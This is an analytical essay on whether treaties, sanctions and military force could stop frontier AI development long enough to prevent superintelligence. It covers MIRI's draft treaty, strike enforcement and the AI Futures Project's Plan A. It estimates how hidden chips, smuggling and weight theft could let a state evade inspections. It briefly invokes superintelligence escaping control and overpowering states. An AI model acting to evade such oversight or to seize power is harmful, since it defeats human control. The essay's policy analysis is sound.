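# Could law, economic pressure and military force prevent advanced AI indefinitely?

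## What would be prevented, by what means, and for how long

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop them, mainly because they fear that people could not control such a system and would not get a second chance. It is an open question whether governments could use any combination of law, economic pressure and military force to prevent superintelligence indefinitely, or could only delay it.

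A stop would have to take effect before superintelligence exists, at the stage of frontier AI. Frontier AI here means the most capable general models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A halt is any stop to that work. It is a pause if it is meant to end and a ban if it has no planned end.

No binding halt on frontier AI exists as of December 2026. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and pushback from President Donald Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

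### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They start with more or less random weights and run the network over vast amounts of text and other data. A training procedure measures the error in each output and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, repeating this for weeks or months. Later rounds of training get the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The company can then run many copies of the model at once for its customers, which engineers call inference.

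*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI development: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". It also includes the people who know how to combine these inputs.

The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same run would take about 400,000 years on a 2024 iPad Pro, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known run, but labs disclose little about their newer models and there has probably been a larger one since. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

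Developers cut the time to months by spreading the work over many chips. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s for Grok 4. The H100 came out in 2022 at $34,000, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and analysts use it as the unit for comparing computing capacity. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. Operators pack dozens of chips into each liquid-cooled cabinet and fill whole campuses with these cabinets. The largest site by power, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for the city of San Diego.

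Few countries can supply electricity on this scale to a whole industry. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but about half of France's and 90% of Britain's. France or Britain could still host one or two giant sites. The sites are hard to hide because their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

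Building a frontier model takes researchers as well as chips and electricity, because they have to find out by experiment which designs, data and training methods work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such experiments rather than to final training runs. The experiments produce know-how that researchers can publish or remember, and this know-how steadily lowers the compute needed for a given ability, a trend the field calls algorithmic progress. A law that stopped only the largest runs would therefore miss much of the work that leads to stronger models.

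### Who controls the chips

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, all American companies, design most AI chips. Huawei designs the leading Chinese ones. The American firms send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns on silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. The chips also need fast, specialised memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of it, and TSMC packages it with the processor.

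A shortage at one step holds up all the others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and memory as the main bottleneck in 2025. In the second half of 2025, the four American designers took nearly all of the world's supply of that memory, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from companies like these. The United States had about 75% of the capacity in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner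 Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Sastry and colleagues used facts of this kind to argue for governing AI through its hardware. Outsiders can detect large clusters, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and auditors can count operations. Only a handful of firms carry out the critical steps of chip production. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control, since anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

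The comparison makes control look somewhat easier than it would be. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped labs probably used less than half of the capacity then in operation. Twenty million H100s is 200 times the size of the cluster that trained Grok 4. A group of governments that took control of every new chip tomorrow would still have to find and monitor the existing ones.

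### Law, economic pressure and force

Law works through rules and penalties on people within a government's reach. A compute cap is a legal upper limit on training compute. Under a licensing rule, a developer needs official approval before starting a training run. A treaty commits governments to impose such rules at home. Some treaty seems necessary because, as Aguirre points out, developers can generally get around a local ban by moving. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

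Training Grok 4 took 500 times the compute allowance. The cluster that probably trained GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, had about 25,000 Nvidia chips of an older type. At full speed, which no real training run reaches, it could use up the allowance in about 37 hours. Existing law is far milder. Several governments impose requirements on models above a compute threshold, but a developer that meets the requirements may still train a larger model.

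Economic pressure raises the cost of building frontier AI or withholds the resources needed to build it. It can work on governments and companies that have not agreed to any restrictions. Sanctions cut a state or a firm off from trade and finance, and limits on investment keep capital away from it. Export controls already have a track record. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. The United States and several allies also control exports of the machines and memory that chipmaking requires. These controls are a precedent for using economic pressure, but less of one for using it to prevent advanced AI, because they hold back one country while American companies build as fast as they can.

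Force would mean damaging or destroying the means of developing advanced AI. An intelligence service might plant malware that corrupts a training run or wrecks a cooling system, and an air force might bomb a data centre or a chip factory. Scher and colleagues propose something similar in their treaty, which lists "Disrupt ASI development if needed" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) among its enforcement measures, after export controls, sanctions and visa bans. In a scheme like theirs, the treaty would bind willing states, economic pressure would be applied to reluctant ones, and force would be used against those that neither had stopped.

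### Three meanings of success

The most modest aim is to delay superintelligence by some years, though the delay could be shorter. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time.

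A more demanding aim is a halt that lasts until whoever has the authority to decide judges that development is safe. Scher and colleagues have this kind of halt in mind, and they think it could take decades. Nobody can know in advance whether it would have to hold for eight years or eighty. It also needs a credible way to decide when development is safe, which a fixed pause doesn't need.

Permanent prevention has no end condition, so it has to survive every later change of government, every war and every advance in chips and methods. In everyday use, "indefinitely" covers both this and a halt that ends once a condition is met, although the two face very different tests. Export controls that set a rival back three years, for instance, succeed as a delay and may help a conditional halt last until the safety work is done, but they contribute almost nothing to permanent prevention.

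### The arithmetic of duration

A halt could collapse because a government withdraws, a legislature repeals the law or inspectors lose access. If the chance of collapse is the same every year, p, the halt survives n years with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Its chance of survival falls to 50% after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) years.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Even odds after | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
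|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 34 years | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

These figures only illustrate how the duration of a halt depends on its risk of failing. Nobody has the data to estimate that risk for an actual AI halt.

Small yearly risks add up quickly. If a halt depends on three governments, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaving in any year, the yearly chance of collapse is close to 3%, and the halt has about an even chance of collapsing within 23 years. A 90% chance of lasting a century requires a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.1%.

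If the yearly risk of collapse is a constant p above zero, however small, the probability that the halt survives n years, (1 − p)ⁿ, approaches zero as n grows, so the halt is certain to collapse eventually. It can have a positive probability of lasting for ever only if the yearly risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite and there is no single year in which collapse is certain.

A halt can last indefinitely only if its yearly risk of collapse falls fast enough. If the risk is 1/20 in the first year, 1/21 in the second, 1/22 in the third, and so on, the chance of surviving n years is 19/(19 + n), which is one half after 19 years and 16% after a century. That chance keeps falling towards zero because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. If the risk instead starts at 5% and falls smoothly, halving every ten years, the sum is about 0.75 and the halt has a 47% chance of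 never collapsing.

Such a decline could occur as inspectors gain experience and a generation of officials grows up with the rules in place. But with algorithmic progress, a secret project would need less hardware each year, which by itself would make later years more dangerous than early ones.

The formula tracks the halt, not the arrival of superintelligence. If the halt collapsed, developers would still have to reach superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues call it unclear how much further development that would take. Governments might restore the halt before anyone succeeded, and prevention would then outlast the first agreement. Prevention could also end before the agreement did, if a secret project reached superintelligence while the treaty was still formally in force.

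## The case that a treaty ban could last as long as needed

The people most confident that a ban could last for decades are among those most afraid of superintelligence. They expect it to kill everyone, including whoever builds it, and they think governments that understood this would have no reason to cheat.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known early proposal of this kind in March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster, track all sales of AI chips and cap training compute, lowering the cap as training methods improved. Governments and armies would not be exempt. AI had taken more than 60 years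 to get from the first ideas to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long.

The essay became notorious for a passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to stop large training runs. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he explains that he meant states should defend a ban already in force, using conventional weapons and only after diplomacy had failed. He spelled out the threat because he thinks many wars start when one government fails to foresee what will make another fight, so governments that make such a threat clearly enough should rarely have to carry it out.

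In the 2026 essay, he also argues that only a worldwide ban would work. Even if AI data centres were legal only in Iceland, developers there could still build a superintelligence that killed people everywhere. In his view, partial measures would not save some of those people. Closing down 5% of AI research would delay the deaths slightly but prevent none of them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the full argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online companion includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 countries. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten. Most decisions would need only a simple majority. Scher and colleagues published a revised version of this draft in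 November 2025 that gives control to the United States and China.

### What Scher and colleagues would limit

In the revised version, an Executive Council makes the main decisions. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and both must agree before it can act. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. Other countries can join the agreement without getting a seat on the Council. Scher and colleagues chose this structure because no deal could work without the two leading AI powers, and they expect nearly all other states to follow once those two have signed, some out of fear of superintelligence and some for the benefits of membership, such as the exclusive right to own large numbers of AI chips.

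Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by their abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They limit training compute instead, and set the limits low to leave some room for error and for better methods.

| What a developer wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Train a model with less than 10²² FLOP | The developer may go ahead without telling anyone |
| Train a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and the developer may use only methods on an official list |
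| Train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | No one may do this, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology |
| Add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that predates the agreement | No one may do this |
| Run chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s as one cluster | The owner must keep the chips in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small group with unmonitored chips could therefore break the lower limit but would struggle to break the upper one. People could keep using the models they already have. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them, which no government could take back. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop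 developers from making these models much stronger.

To enforce any of this, governments would first have to find the chips. Under the draft, they would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues' own timetable is slower. They expect governments to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest clusters only in the second year. Most of the world's AI chips are at a few large sites, so the early steps would cover most of the capacity.

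Owners would keep their chips. Those with large data centres would leave them in place and admit inspectors, while those with small clusters might have to move them into a shared building and use them remotely. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to the facility that installed it, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan, which many governments do not recognise as a state, would need a special arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the one that already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

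Scher and colleagues also considered getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to build them, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Countries give up less by joining if the chips are kept, but a country that breaks the agreement can then develop advanced AI much faster.

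### Limits on research

Better algorithms would make a compute cap less effective over time, so the agreement would restrict research too. Scher and colleagues would ban or closely supervise work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They would do the same for work on spreading a training run over many small sites and on developing better AI chips. Research on narrow uses such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis could continue.

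They argue that few enough people are involved for this to be feasible. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. They cite as precedent a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. The courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional.

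In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The United States and China might each set some chips aside before the inspectors arrived and assign a few of their top scientists to a secret project. Checking on a few thousand people also helps only while people do the research. If AI systems do most of it, inspectors have to find out what the models are working on, which Scher expects to be much harder.

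### A prohibited training run in a country that has not signed

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes a hypothetical case in which North Korea steals chips and builds a data centre that no inspector can enter. Suppose this data centre has 10,000 H100s and North Korea has refused to join the agreement.

It could have bought the chips only from smugglers, because members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025, so 10,000 more would not be remarkable.

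The chips would draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site of this size from its buildings and power supply. An engineer might also reveal the site, since the agreement offers asylum to people who report violations.

Once training began, the cluster would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. No government could react that fast, but the model would still be far behind the frontier by then. The same cluster would need about 19 months to match the compute used to train Grok 4, giving other countries time to respond. How much time they have depends heavily on the number of chips and the quality of the methods. With 100,000 H100s, North Korea would match Grok 4's training compute in two months.

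Under the draft's definitions, anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence, so the coalition would not have to show that North Korea was doing so. The two governments would presumably start with a private warning. Yudkowsky suggests telling North Korea that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that they will destroy the data centre unless North Korea shuts it down. The two governments could also ask to inspect the site. A treaty member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, but North Korea, as a non-member, would not.

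The next steps would be trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons.

If none of this worked, or if there was no time to try it, any member could use force. The draft lists cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member would need credible evidence of a violation, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate, but it would not need the Council's prior permission. It would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or use the operation to overthrow the government. The attack would have to end once the coalition confirmed that the project was over, or once North Korea had verifiably given up or destroyed the chips.

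The other members would have promised not to treat such a strike as an act of aggression, but North Korea would have made no such promise, and Yudkowsky puts its arsenal at about 50 nuclear bombs. He doubts that its leaders would use them, because they know what would happen to them if they did, but he would order the strike despite the risk. A reader who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone may agree, but one who puts the danger at 1% has much less reason to risk a nuclear attack to destroy a data center.

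North Korea is also a convenient example because it is much weaker than the countries enforcing the ban. If the United States or China openly broke the agreement, it could use clusters of 100,000 chips or more, pass the limit in under three hours and reach the scale of Grok 4 within weeks. The other could respond with force only by attacking a nuclear superpower. Scher and colleagues mention precautions, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. Without these precautions, the ban lasts only as long as both governments want it to.

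### The argument from shared danger

Advocates expect both to keep wanting the ban, mainly because cheating would bring no benefit. Secretly keeping nuclear weapons gives a country an advantage over its rivals, but Scher thinks secretly building a superintelligence would not, because a system that nobody can control would kill its builders along with everyone else.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another part of the book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a country would defect only if its leaders did not understand the threat. North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them against its enemies, because its leaders do not want to die. If they came to see superintelligence as certain death, the same motive would keep them from building it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless leader might go ahead if he believed that AI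 had a 95% chance of bringing him great wealth and power and only a 5% chance of killing everyone.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this belief. Let q be the probability, in a leader's opinion, that building superintelligence kills everyone. Let G be the value he places on winning and L the loss he attaches to extinction. On these assumptions, building it looks worthwhile to him if

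(1 − q) × G > q × L.

At q = 5%, he goes ahead unless he considers extinction at least 19 times as bad as winning is good. At q = 95%, he goes ahead only if he considers winning more than 19 times as good as extinction is bad, and hardly anyone does. If leaders share Yudkowsky's view of the danger, the argument is very strong.

Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments stop. That may well be reason enough to sign, but it would deter cheating less than a higher chance would. At 10%, a leader who considers extinction less than nine times as bad as winning is good would still take the gamble. Most people would find that monstrous, but the ban has to hold for every government that can get enough chips, under every leader it has over several decades.

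The calculation also assumes that nobody else will build superintelligence if this leader holds back. If he suspects that a rival's secret project is close to success, he may think that he faces the danger whatever he does, and that he might as well try to build superintelligence first, using a system he trusts more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

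Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if the governments of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all believed that their survival depended on the ban, even a leader who disagreed would be unlikely to challenge them. On this view, only the most powerful states have to believe in the danger, because fear of them would restrain the rest. Advocates would therefore have fewer governments to persuade, though these include all the ones that are hardest to coerce.

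The governments would also have to keep believing that advanced AI is dangerous even if the halt succeeded. If safety research went well, their estimates of the danger would fall, probably at different speeds. After thirty years, one government might put the risk at 5% while its partner still put it at 50%. The first would then have a reason to leave the treaty that it did not have at the start.

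### Why it might take decades

Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the danger considerably but might not be enough. Nobody knows how hard it will be to align a superintelligence, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They want an agreement that can last a long time because governments can end it early if the problem turns out to be easier than feared. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power in a few hands.

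The draft therefore has no expiry date. Members would meet every three years to review it, and a country could leave only after giving a year's notice and giving up its large clusters. Loosening the limits would require the consent of both the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues say protects against short-term political pressure.

The same vetoes make the limits hard to tighten. If a new method made training with 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous, the head of the technical body could lower the limit at once, but only for thirty days. After that, the old limit would return unless both governments consented to keep the new one. Each government could also block an inspection on its own territory, since the Council must approve inspections unanimously. In the draft that accompanies the book, a majority of the 15 members could overrule a single country on both matters, but the United States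 and China would be less likely to sign a treaty that let others outvote them.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite nuclear weapons as evidence that such a regime can last. There has been no large-scale nuclear war in the eighty years since the first atomic bomb, and they think another eighty years before superintelligence "might well be enough". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky adds that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments slowed it for decades without one. But slowing the spread of nuclear weapons is much easier than maintaining a ban on superintelligence. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues point out that a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one such failure.

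### What its advocates concede

Scher and colleagues claim that their agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". They wrote this in November 2025 and kept the wording when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They acknowledge that further advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. Researchers might find an approach that needs far fewer chips, which would leave inspectors monitoring the wrong thing. Companies might also train models that are dangerous merely to run. The draft agreement puts its strictest controls on training because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research very much by themselves. AI has advanced a long way since then. If existing models can now do this, governments would also have to control how people use them, which would be far more intrusive.

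Supporters of a ban also concede that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will often seems to be missing until it appears. An alarming accident or a surge of public support could change the situation quickly.

Scher and colleagues sketch a plan in six stages. In the first, the United States and China jointly declare certain uses of AI off limits, and each starts to track the chips on its own territory. In the second stage, they set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems each year and announce large training runs in advance. In the third, they negotiate limits and test inspection methods together. The full agreement takes effect only in the fourth stage. The fifth is for safety research and preparing society, and in the sixth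 the world builds superintelligence.

A gradual approach is more realistic than an immediate treaty, but riskier. Scher warned in his 2025 talk that a government that expects inspectors in a year could use that year to build a secret data centre. The notes to the book's draft treaty advise against taking smaller steps first, because it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clearer.

### Permanent, or until it is safe

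Scher and colleagues propose a long conditional halt, since their plan ends with building superintelligence. Before lifting it, they would want to see years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global supervision. They leave the details open, and their proposed agreement has no procedure for deciding whether these conditions have been met, apart from the general rule that the United States and China must both agree to any change. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to gain time, though they expect to need a great deal of it.

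In *A Narrow Path* (2024), ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, proposed measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would use the time to build lasting international institutions and a better science of AI safety. Twenty years is a much easier target than eighty. If the yearly risk of a halt collapsing is constant, it must stay below about 3.4% for the halt to have at least an even chance of lasting 20 years, and below about 0.9% for 80 years.

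In a more recent essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti (2026) calls for a prohibition without saying how long it should last or what would end it. His reason is that no technical solution is in sight, which suggests that a solution might change his mind. He proposes export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services against countries outside the treaty, but does not mention airstrikes.

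Leaders also need to believe somewhat less to accept Miotti's account of the shared danger. He warns of extinction too, but he stresses that a superintelligence could overpower any state's security forces. A ruler who doubts that AI would kill everyone may still not want something in his country that is stronger than his army. Miotti sees signs that the political coalition is growing. In late 2025, Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen, who agree on little else, all called for a prohibition, and more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have since warned of the danger. But he thinks little time is left to act, because within a few years building superintelligence could take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible.

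Anthony Aguirre comes closest to asking for permanent prevention. In *Keep the Future Human* he argues that some kinds of AI should not be built, especially systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence. People would instead develop powerful tools and keep making the decisions themselves. He proposes a compute cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a thousand times higher than MIRI's and about twice what xAI used for Grok 4. Companies could therefore keep models close to those of 2025. He sets no date for lifting the cap, but he would let governments raise it by international agreement.

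## The case that a halt can only buy a limited number of years

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI want a halt that can last for decades. Other researchers share much of their fear but doubt that any agreement would hold that long. Because they expect a halt to fail eventually, they first ask what people would need to get done before then.

The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes what its authors would like to happen instead. In their scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. *AI 2040* doesn't predict that governments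 will adopt the plan, but it tries to predict what would follow if they did.

### Why the delay has to end

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the group would not wait longer. He thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

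A government might also have hidden some chips, and with enough time it could use them to overtake everyone who had complied. Even if nobody cheats, chips and methods keep improving, and one day a university department may have enough hardware to train a dangerous model. Inspections would then fail, because a secret project would need only a few scattered machines. Alexander thinks governments could slow this progress cheaply but could stop it only with authoritarian measures or by holding back the whole economy.

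The risk of other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also accumulates while the world waits for an AI that might help prevent them. At some point another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. Alexander guesses that this point is decades away, not centuries.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also doubts that restraint could last very long. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, expects algorithmic progress, which is harder to monitor than compute, to make any chips outside the agreement's control more and more powerful. How long a halt can last then depends on how much compute is outside that control and how fast algorithms improve.

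### From the deal to 2040

In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. Development stops temporarily, and by 2030 the two governments have the equipment to monitor each other's data centres. They then let companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models again, but only in monitored data centres and below a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise together.

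Around 2035 the governments stop raising the ceiling. The best models now match top human experts, and companies run millions or even billions of copies. The economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work. The governments hold the ceiling there for about five years while the AIs work on alignment. In 2040 they hand some powers over to AIs they have come to trust, and work on superintelligence begins soon afterwards.

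MIRI's treaty would keep AI close to its present level. Plan A would let AI become far more capable, stopping just short of superintelligence, so people would be much more tempted to build superintelligence and much more able to do so.

Carlsmith calls a plain stop "red-lighting" and approving further development, once it is safe enough, "green-lighting". He expects rivals to find green-lighting much harder to organise, since they could hardly evaluate each other's models without sharing algorithms and other secrets. Governments could write a condition for loosening the limits into the agreement, but they would still have to agree on whether a particular model met it.

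Plan A would leave few such secrets, because companies would have to publish all their AI research, though not the weights of their models. Outside scientists could then check a company's safety claims, and dozens of companies around the world could catch up with the leaders. That addresses one of Carlsmith's main worries, that international restraint tends to concentrate AI development, and power, in a few hands.

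But anyone running a secret project could read the research too. The authors therefore want most progress to come from adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy, and as little as possible from better algorithms. They expect publication itself to slow work on algorithms, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors can use at once. Critics replied that being first would still be worth a lot, and that the freedom to publish attracts good researchers. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has since conceded that most of the slowdown in research would have to come from regulators.

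One critic thinks regulators could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. He imagines a small American agency that hears from academics that an Indian company's model has become subtly smarter, but the published paper is too vague to show why. By the time officials have raised the matter with India, several other companies have copied the method, and no president wants an international crisis over it.

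### Finding the chips

Plan A assumes that each government will cheat if it can. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy while so few factories make them. They would find existing chips by looking for large data centres and tracing the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would then move these chips into licensed data centres where each side could inspect the other's work. According to Alexander, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

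The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would account for 98.5% of existing chips. China and the United States could therefore each keep about 1.5% of their chips for a secret project.

Inspectors would also have to know what companies were doing with the other 98.5%. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) addresses a version of this problem by proposing that each company log every task its chips perform and publish the totals. In its example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of compute it spends on making models more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses much of the rest to serve customers. The paper found that basic logs would not be reliable enough if companies tried hard to cheat, but that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, more compute could escape oversight inside the licensed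 data centres than outside them.

### How many years the hidden chips allow

Alexander reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" before its AI could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage. A branch of the scenario about a secret Chinese project seems to have the project match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044, 14 years after monitoring begins. A restart in 2040 would come only three or four years before those milestones.

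The estimate rests mainly on a difference in compute. The secret Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, ten times as many as at the end of 2025, and companies use about half of them for AI research and development. The secret project therefore has about 1/200 of the frontier's research compute. Its 500,000 H100s fit the 1.5% figure reasonably well. If China owns 15% of the world's chips, its share in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of supercomputers, 1.5% of its stock is 450,000.

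The authors combined a model of AI progress with a model of secret sites, but a much cruder calculation shows why the answer could be around 14 years. Suppose that frontier companies were about one year from superintelligence when the pause began, and that a project's speed grows with the square root of its compute. A project with 1/200 of the compute would be about 14 times slower, since √200 ≈ 14, and would need 14 years for that last year of work. The answer changes a great deal if speed depends on compute more weakly or more strongly. Let speed be proportional to compute raised to the power a:

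| Hidden chips, in H100 equivalents | Years needed if a = 0.3 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| 660,000 | 4.5 | 12 | 34 |
| 1.6 million | 3.5 | 8 | 18 |

The larger numbers of chips come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. These chips are hidden from American officials, but the Chinese government could find many of them and declare them. If it wanted to cheat instead, it would have a large stock that nobody could trace through sales records. Some would be worn out by the 2030s, and the secret project could not easily replace them.

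The table leaves out the research that other companies publish during the pause and the possible theft of a model's weights, both of which would shorten the time. In the scenario, guards search everyone who leaves a licensed data centre, and the connections are so slow that copying the weights over them would take decades. If a spy got the weights out anyway, the secret project could start from 2035's models instead of 2030's, and most of the 14 years would be gone.

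The team treats its figure as tentative. In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) says the team is still very uncertain about the best strategy. Its members had different intuitions, particularly about secret projects, and they call their published model a best guess.

### Compute that can be bombed

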